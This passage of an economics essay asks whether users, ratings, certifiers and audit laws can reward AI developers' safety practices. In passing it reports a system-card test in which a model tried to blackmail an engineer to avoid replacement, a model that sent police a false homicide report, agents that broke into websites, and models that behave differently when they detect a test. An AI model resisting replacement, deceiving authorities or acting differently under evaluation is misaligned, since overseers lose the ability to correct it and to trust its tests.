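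OpenAI's openness about the deal also made the boycott possible. A developer that expects users to punish only the conduct they know about has a reason to announce less, especially when its work is classified.

Grok gained users despite its image scandal. The scandal was as visible, as easy to understand and as clearly one company's responsibility as the Pentagon deal, and users had several other chatbots to choose from. One likely reason is that many of the people who objected were not Grok customers, while some customers wanted the images. ChatGPT's much broader audience was more likely to include people who objected to the Pentagon deal and had a subscription to cancel.

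## Which disclosures and ratings could users act on?

The boycott of ChatGPT gave developers a reason to announce less, but an argument that economists call unravelling gives them a reason to disclose more. If buyers treat silence as bad news, almost every seller does better by revealing how good its product is, even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both set out this argument in 1981.

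### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose three AI developers know how careful they are, but users don't. The careful developer's precautions are worth $9 a month to a user, the average developer's $6 and the careless developer's $3. If all three say nothing, users will assume each is average and pay $6 extra. The careful developer gains by publishing proof, because users will then pay it $9 extra. Users now know that a silent developer is either average or careless, so they will pay it only $4.50 extra. The average developer therefore gains by publishing too. Users can then infer that the developer still silent is the careless one, and will pay it only $3 extra.

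Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a seller can hold back information but cannot lie. If developers can lie, a careless one can publish the same claims as a careful one, so users cannot tell the two apart by their claims.

Even when users can trust what developers publish, the process may stop halfway. Some users will not notice that a developer has published nothing. Publishing can also be costly, because a developer that documents a weakness gives its critics something to quote and gives people who sue it evidence that it knew. The table shows what the average developer earns per user once the careful one has published, if users who do not notice its silence still credit it with $6:

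| Situation | If it publishes | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| All users notice silence, and publishing is free | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| Only half of users notice silence | $6.00 | $5.25 |
| Publishing costs $1 per user | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| Only half notice, and publishing costs $1 | $5.00 | $5.25 |

Neither problem alone keeps the average developer quiet, but the two together do. The careless developer then also earns $5.25, for precautions worth $3.

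Erlei and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that makers of healthier food tend to publish nutrition information voluntarily, while other makers often do not, and that compulsory nutrition labels changed what people bought.

Publishing safety information became riskier for AI developers and evaluators in 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into websites or misbehaved in tests. Some of these incidents became public because the developers reported them. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that one of its models had sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported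 that the investigation also covers METR, which both companies had asked to analyse their incidents. Investigators may have good reasons to question all three, but other developers and evaluators could conclude that it is safer to write less down.

### System cards

Developers make most of their voluntary safety disclosures in system cards, reports they publish when they release a model. A system card typically describes the tests the developer ran, the results, and the safeguards it added. This information is mainly about the product, though it also covers the developer's conduct insofar as it shows which tests took place and whether outsiders took part. The developer chooses which evidence to include, and Erlei and colleagues warn that companies can pick favourable test results and say little about limitations.

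A developer that publishes unfavourable test results can look less safe than one that publishes nothing. In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that, in a fictional test scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The result made headlines, and readers could easily have concluded that Claude was more dangerous than models whose developers had not run such a test. A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Specialists complained, but ordinary customers could not have noticed the omission without knowing that such reports exist.

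Few users are likely to read system cards, which can be more than a hundred pages long. Researchers, journalists and business customers can read them on users' behalf, but there seems to be no study of whether the cards have changed which chatbot people choose.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) condenses much of this material into a letter grade for each company. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wants the grades to create "reputational pressure". For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance, information sharing and existential safety (a company's plans for keeping extremely advanced AI under control). They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

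| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

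Someone choosing between Claude and Grok could act on a gap this wide. The gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to interpret, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. If the experts' scores for a company typically lie about 0.5 from their average, and their errors are independent, two equally careful companies would differ by at least 0.38 by chance about one time in six. The real gap may be more reliable than this estimate implies, since the same seven people graded both companies, but outsiders cannot check.

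The experts noticed that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development, and recommended that it reverse the change. They also criticised its "questionable military engagements". But Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, so a user who saw only the grade would not have learned of either criticism.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they took the last four places. The experts may have counted the lack of a response against them, or the companies may have had little good to report. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, said that the institute's framework did not suit its approach.

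The experts graded conduct mostly from documents, which are easy to produce. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways companies could raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", which for several companies include publishing a full safety framework. A company can publish a framework and not follow it. The institute reports that published frameworks sometimes lack independent audits and clear rules about who decides, and that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

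Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both editions, four received a lower grade in the summer, three received the same grade and one received a higher grade. The index may still have had some effect, since the grades might have fallen further without it. Nobody seems to have measured whether users switched because of the grades.

### Points for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, awards a company up to 100 points for how much it reveals about its main model, on subjects such as training data, risk reduction and economic impact. A company that honestly described poor safety practices could score well, and a careful but secretive one would score badly, because disclosure is the only conduct the index measures.

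The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a change in what the researchers counted, since the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*). Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. The 13 companies formed three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points (Stanford University, 2025). IBM scored highest, but few consumers are choosing whether to use an IBM model.

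Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers had to write the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Its index covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, and all three companies have released newer models since.

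The four companies that sell only to businesses were considerably more open than the others. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they averaged about five times as many points for disclosing how they built their models as the nine companies that sell partly or wholly to consumers. Business customers may have demanded the information, but four companies are a small group and may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers concluded that a company's openness depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry. If that is right, consumers are not yet putting much pressure on developers to be open.

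### Ratings of the product itself

Parents can get more direct advice from Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media and technology for families. Its testers use a product as young people would and rate the risk, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. They judge the product, not the developer's practices. Because they collect the evidence themselves, a developer cannot improve its rating by publishing a policy.

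In October 2026, a child safety group rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI had launched the mode in August with extra protections for users under 18. The testers wrote 390 messages about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number in reply to 33 per cent of those 201 messages before the launch, and to 23 per cent in the teen mode. The testers also linked a dozen teenagers' accounts to parents' accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but ChatGPT did not alert the parents.

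OpenAI objected to the test of the alerts because alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account. Some protections did work. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that the chatbot refused sexual role-play and that the substance of its answers in a crisis had improved. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, pays for part of this testing. This funding makes an unfavourable rating more convincing, though it could make a favourable one suspect.

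A parent can act on such a rating by keeping a child off the product, as the testers recommended. Finding a better product is harder. In an earlier list, Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* rated Google's Gemini with teen protections as high risk and Meta AI as an unacceptable risk. There seem to be no figures on how many parents changed their children's chatbot in response.

In *AI products need a key benchmark*, Common Sense Media explains that it models its ratings on independent crash tests. Like crash tests, the ratings concern the people who use the product. Newer tests cover behaviour that can affect others. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a comparison of how leading models behave as agents, in which models that anyone can download did worst. Such a test could help a business decide which agent to trust with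 its files. But a model can behave well in a test even if its developer stores the weights carelessly.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that warns people while they use a chatbot. The extension sends each exchange to a second AI, usually from another company, which checks it for 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery and invented facts. In a two-week study, nearly all of the 45 participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour in any way the researchers could detect. The extension checks only what a single conversation can reveal, which excludes most safety practices.

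### What made other labels work

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known rating that consumers used. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display their latest inspection result as a letter grade. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

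*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputes the finding that the grades improved health. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Applying the original method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, produced the same apparent improvement. The evidence that diners responded to the grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that the grades made anyone healthier.

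Restaurant hygiene grades have several advantages over an AI safety grade. Inspectors visit the kitchen, whereas the experts behind the AI Safety Index mostly read documents. The grade is posted by the door, where people are deciding whether to eat, and there is usually another restaurant nearby. Diners also have a personal reason to heed a C, since they may fall ill if they ignore it. App stores could similarly show a safety grade next to the download button, but that would not give inspectors access to the developer's offices.

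Grades can also lead companies to improve the grade without improving the quality behind it. Erlei and colleagues note that when US authorities published report cards on health care, some providers responded by choosing which patients to treat. An AI developer could similarly skip a test it expected its model to fail.

Security labels for connected devices, such as cameras and televisions, resemble AI ratings more closely, because buyers can't see how well a manufacturer has protected a device. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between hypothetical products. Participants were more likely to choose a device if it had a security label, and they were generally willing to pay as much for security as for extra functions. They were not spending their own money, so the amounts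 may be too high. They were also protecting their own homes. Still, the study suggests that people can use a simple label about security they cannot inspect.

Users with full information may avoid bad AI systems but still underuse good ones. In the simulated AI market of Erlei and colleagues, one group saw two scores for every system, which together revealed whether it was a lemon. They avoided the lemons, but handed over only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. They earned around 20 per cent less than they would have by always using a good system. A careful developer could similarly lose users who read an honest account of its system's risks and decide to do without AI.

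### Promises built into the company

A developer can also make its promises more believable by limiting what its owners gain from breaking them. Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) explains nonprofits this way. A nonprofit can make a surplus, but the people who control it may not pay that surplus out to themselves. A donor who pays for food in a distant famine cannot check that it arrives, so she has reason to prefer an organisation whose managers could not legally keep the money they didn't spend on food.

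Suppose cutting a promised precaution would save an AI developer $1 million, and the person in charge would give up as much as $200,000 to keep her word. If she owns the company, she gains the full $1 million and makes the cut. If she runs a nonprofit and can turn only a tenth of the saving into higher pay or a nicer office, she would gain $100,000, so she keeps the precaution. She is equally honest in both cases, but the nonprofit form reduces her gain from breaking her word to less than she would give up to keep it. The nonprofit form would not help if she wanted to cut the precaution for another reason, such as beating a rival to a more powerful model.

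OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, it set up a subsidiary that could pay investors a capped return, at first up to 100 times their investment. In October 2025, it turned this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's board. After negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee also kept the power to stop a release.

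The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. But the company can pay its profits to shareholders, and in Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting that balance. A public benefit corporation therefore gives customers less reassurance than a strict nonprofit would.

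The advantage of corporate form as a signal is that anyone can look it up. But OpenAI's history shows that a company can win trust under one form and later adopt another. The form also leaves managers a lot of freedom. The AI Safety Index, for example, recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks.

### The law on deceptive claims

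Laws against deception could supply the condition that Grossman and Milgrom assumed, by penalizing false claims. They target what people in AI call safety-washing, or claiming more or better safety work than a developer has done. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

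On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, Axios reported. The agency asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials so its staff could compare what the companies did with what they told customers. Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November, it had not announced an enforcement action against either company, according to Infobae, and opening an investigation does not amount to accusing a company of wrongdoing. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

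The FTC had already looked into OpenAI's claims in 2023. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes how the agency asked for the company's statements about the limits and risks of its products, and for any research into how consumers understood them. Such research would help the agency judge whether a claim misled users.

Eight states went further in October 2026 and sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This amounts to an allegation of safety-washing, though the complaints don't use the term. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* that the states want tougher safeguards. OpenAI replied that it has built protections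 for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. If the cases go to trial, lawyers could obtain internal records that no customer or outside rater has seen, and a court would have to consider what counts as "adequate" testing.

The threat of a lawsuit deters lying only if the expected penalty is large enough. Suppose a careless developer saves $50 million by skipping tests and earns another $50 million because customers believe it ran them. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a court will find the claim false, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to make the lie unprofitable. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. State penalties and lost customers would add to the cost of being caught.

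Deception law is easiest to enforce against specific statements. If a developer writes that outside experts tested its model for six weeks before release, investigators can ask for the contract and the dates, whereas a statement that it takes safety seriously gives them almost nothing to check. Users therefore have more reason to believe the specific statement, but a cautious company lawyer may prefer the vague one.

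## When does a safety certificate deserve trust?

Courts and regulators usually examine a developer's safety claims after something has gone wrong. A certifier can examine them beforehand and from inside the company, unlike experts who grade developers mostly from documents. An article in Fortune (2026) pointed out that the companies that build the models currently also decide what counts as passing a test.

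### One inspection for every buyer

If a thorough inspection of OpenAI cost $5 million, no subscriber would pay for it alone, but split among ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying customers, it would come to 5 cents each. A certifier inspects once and gives everyone the result.

A certifier can also see information that a developer could not safely publish. Publishing the details of how a company guards its model weights would help thieves, but a certifier can read them in confidence.

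Even professional investors could use the help. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper, cites a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73 per cent thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

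Buyers are hard to charge for an inspection because anyone can use the result for free once it is public. The developer is usually more willing to pay, since a good result brings it customers, but then the certifier depends on the companies it judges for its income.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that even an honest certifier may tell buyers almost nothing if it has no competitors. Suppose developers' precautions are worth between $0 and $10 a month to a user, spread evenly across that range. Users cannot see the precautions, so they pay for the average level they expect. A single certifier inspects developers, sets a pass mark and charges the same fee to every developer that passes. It can charge at most the difference between what users pay a certified developer and what they pay an uncertified one.

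| Pass mark | Developers that pass | Users pay if certified | Users pay if not certified | Highest fee | Certifier's income per developer in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $5.00 | $0 | $5 | $5.00 |
| $5 | 50% | $7.50 | $2.50 | $5 | $2.50 |
| $8 | 20% | $9.00 | $4.00 | $5 | $1.00 |

A stricter pass mark would lose the certifier clients without letting it charge more, so its most profitable policy is to certify everyone. Users then learn nothing from the certificate, but every developer still needs one because users would assume that an uncertified developer was the most careless of all. Careful and careless developers both collect $5 from each user and hand it to the certifier. Users would learn far more if the certifier published each developer's exact score. But the certifier's most profitable fee would then be $2.50, only half of the developers would pay it, and the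 certifier's average income would fall to $1.25.

The certifier in Lizzeri's model would certify every product except any that were worse than useless to buyers. The model takes quality as fixed. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose their quality. A monopoly certifier then led sellers to provide some quality, but less than they would have if buyers had been fully informed.

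Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But he assumed that certifiers follow their announced rules and that buyers know those rules. If buyers cannot tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, certifiers may compete by being lenient.

### When the company being rated pays

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made this change a few years before Standard & Poor's, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings before and after Standard & Poor's followed. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.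 This is fairly strong evidence that payment affected the ratings, because both agencies were judging the same bonds.

Decades later, the agencies gave their highest grade to many securities built from risky American mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Payment by issuers cannot fully explain these mistaken ratings, since the agencies also relied on poor models and few people foresaw how far house prices would fall.

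A company can even get a flattering result from honest certifiers, by going to several and publishing only the best verdict. Suppose each certifier makes honest mistakes and passes a careless developer 20 per cent of the time. If the developer can try three certifiers whose mistakes are independent, its chance of at least one pass is 49 per cent. A user who at first thought the developer equally likely to be careful or careless should be 83 per cent confident in it after a pass from a single certifier, but only 67 per cent confident if it might have tried three. (Both figures assume that careful developers always pass.)

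Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that shopping for ratings does more damage when products are complex, because honest raters then disagree more. AI safety practices are complex to rate, and evaluators have no settled method. Developers would gain less from shopping around if certifiers had to announce each inspection before it began and publish every result.

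Compulsory certification can have the same conflict of interest. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* notes that the US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of its safety oversight before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Forum AI evaluates AI models and would benefit from more outside certification, but the facts of the Boeing case do not depend on Forum AI's account.

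### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Researchers have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

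About half of the factories kept the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to back-check the auditors' work by repeating some of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), but the true figure was 59 per cent. If every factory they reported was over the limit, 56 per cent of the factories with clean reports were over it too. A clean report was therefore very weak evidence of compliance, since it lowered the chance that a factory was breaking the limit only from 59 to 56 per cent.

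Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution standard. Many of them also audited factories under the old system, where they kept giving false reports. The difference therefore seems to have come from the incentives, not from the auditors' characters or skills.

The factories responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

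The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or back-checks without random assignment. The reports also went to a regulator that could punish factories, including by closing them. If only customers had read them, the factories might not have changed. Back-checking an AI audit would also be harder, because chimney emissions are much easier to measure than how well a developer monitors its models. A second team could repeat tests on a model cheaply, but it would have to visit the company again to check a security audit.

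### Honest audits of the wrong thing

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways certification can mislead buyers. A firm may hold a certificate without meeting the criteria, as many of Gujarat's factories did with their clean reports. Or it may meet criteria that do little to produce the result people care about. Better auditors can prevent only the first problem.

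The best-known certificate for AI companies, ISO/IEC 42001, illustrates the second problem. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this standard for how organisations manage AI in December 2023. Private certification bodies check whether an organisation has set an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its systems, audited itself, and corrected the problems it found. The organisation chooses which of its activities to submit for certification, and it hires and pays the certification body. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

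ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit how dangerous a model may be or specify how many weeks of testing a release needs. A developer could assess a serious risk, record a decision to accept it, and keep its certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI, from international guidelines to consumer labels. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on independent assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but gave it no credit for evidence of real-world effects or for giving buyers a usable signal.

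Checking how a company is managed can still be worthwhile. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management. In these studies, certified companies were more likely to follow good environmental practices, and companies that followed those practices performed better. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate in the first place.

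Other certificates exist, though none seems designed for a frontier developer's safety practices:

- IEEE CertifAIEd, from an engineers' association, assesses AI products against ethical criteria.
- The Digital Trust Label, from the Swiss Digital Initiative, is for digital services. It was the only one of the ten instruments that Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated strong as a signal to buyers.
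- SOC 2 is an auditing standard for how securely a service company handles its customers' data. It covers a customer's own data better than it covers harm to outsiders.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues would have certifiers review paperwork and also examine what AI systems do in the world, including whether they benefit people. This would suit a medical chatbot, because a certifier could track how its patients fare. It would work less well for rare disasters, because a careless developer can go years without one. If certificates counted benefits, a very useful chatbot might also be certified despite its developer's careless security.

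Auditors can directly test precautions against rare disasters. They could hire people to try to steal a model's weights, or they could misuse the model on purpose to see whether the monitoring team notices. Tests of the model's own behavior are less dependable because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues note, models may behave differently when they detect a test.

### The new audit schemes

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. Under SB 813, the state has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law lets a verifier accept the market rate from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

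According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft of the law would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the harm occurred, unless the victim could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to seek verification at all.

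The companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. They may not look for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from working for the company for a year after the audit, which would have done more to stop auditors from being lenient with a future employer.

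Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares Illinois's SB 315 with the laws in California and New York. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have technical expertise and also assess the developer's internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published.

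The main weakness of the Illinois audit may be the standard it applies. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they handle catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with. For example, Anthropic's framework became easier to comply with when the company dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

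The penalties are also small for companies of this size. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 12 minutes. If a bad report were published and customers or investors noticed, it could cost a developer much more than the fine.

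The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the one-page document names no auditors and does not specify what they have to test.

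The White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the public sees | What follows failure | Source |
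|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer, at market rates | The state's criteria for verifiers, with no duty to publish audit results | No penalty for the developer, but a verifier can lose its designation for misconduct | GovBuddy |
| AB 1405, California | The company, from a public register | Left open, within rules on conflicts of interest | Details of the auditor, while the report goes to the audited company | The state can strike off an auditor that breaks the rules | CalMatters |
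| SB 315, Illinois | The developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaking the law | Carahsoft |
| White House accord | The company | The company | No stated duty to publish | The board committee follows up, with no legal penalty | Mondaq |

Only the Illinois law combines a compulsory audit with a public report and a penalty. None of the four has anyone other than the company assign the auditor, whereas in Gujarat the researchers did.

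Some developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Dario Amodei proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work there every day could notice things that an annual audit would miss, such as a test that managers cancelled to meet a deadline. A higher chance of detection would lower the safety premium needed to keep a developer careful.

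But buyers benefit only if they learn what the evaluators find. Because the pledges are voluntary, each company can decide who the evaluators are, who pays them, what they may publish and what happens after a bad finding. It could also end the arrangement if the findings became embarrassing. An evaluator would be much more useful to customers if it had the right to publish without the company's permission and a contract the company could not cancel early.

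### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a certificate could let a careful developer earn a commercial reward without publishing weaknesses that would help its competitors and people who want to sue it.

They answer the objection that AI companies are not ready for certification by arguing that frontier developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could verify and make comparable. They reply to those who prefer regulation that certification can start while legislators are still working, and can later show which companies exceed the legal minimum.

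Their answer on cost seems too optimistic for frontier safety. A developer's records show what it chose to test and write down. To learn what the developer left out, a certifier would have to collect its own evidence, as Cihon and colleagues recommend.

The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes the usual plan for such checks, in which the state sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers that compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2019 OpenAI paper on cooperation, developed a version called "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency would and can update their standards faster.

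The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers, which gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurers judging the risk would have their own money at stake. The same objection applies outside California. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, the largest developers would hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would give companies some legal protection in court, but not full protection.

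SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result only partly answers this objection. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years if it reports no serious problems. Failing the developer would put $20 million at risk. If a false pass had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, honesty would be more profitable only if the auditor expected discovery to cost it more than $200 million. The pressure would be stronger than in ordinary accounting because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one could cost a specialised auditor much of its income.

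Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed a scheme that would make leniency riskier for verifiers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* sets out the scheme, and *Liability for Misuse of Models* reviews it. Certified developers would be immune from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. If the government revoked a verifier's licence for negligence, every developer that verifier had certified would lose this immunity, so developers would have a reason to avoid verifiers with lax standards. But the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so exposed several of the country's largest technology companies to lawsuits at once.

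The review suggests requiring verifiers to publish their methods and results and to deposit money that they would lose if they were careless. A deposit would work better than the threat of losing future business, because a verifier that expects to close in a few years has little future business to lose.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a simpler change. A state could collect a fee from every large developer into a common fund, pay verifiers from it, assign them at random, and have a second team repeat part of their work. This would remove the conflict that worries LawAI while keeping the private expertise that Hadfield and Ball want. SB 813 already provides for a list of designated verifiers to choose from. Random assignment would work even with only three or four competent verifiers, though a verifier might still hope for other work from the same developers, such as consulting or paid research.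 The fund would also have to pay enough to attract people the developers would like to hire.

A truthful audit also needs to have consequences. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from an online forum, argues that evaluating models for dangerous capabilities achieves little unless regulations require action when the results are worrying. The essay overlooks the pressure that published results can put on a company, but the Gujarat case is consistent with its argument, because the factories there had a regulator to fear. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that a certificate may change nothing if buyers choose AI by price, convenience, speed or brand. They would therefore write certification into the rules that large organisations follow when they buy, invest or insure. SOC 2 spread in this way after business customers began to demand it from their suppliers. This shows that buyers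 can make a voluntary audit almost compulsory, but not that the audit made their data safer.

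## What changes when the harm falls on everyone and not on the user?

Even if an independent auditor inspected every AI developer and every user understood the results, a self-interested user would have almost no reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A person gets her share of a public benefit whether or not she helps pay for it, so she may let others pay.

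### What $3 of safety buys

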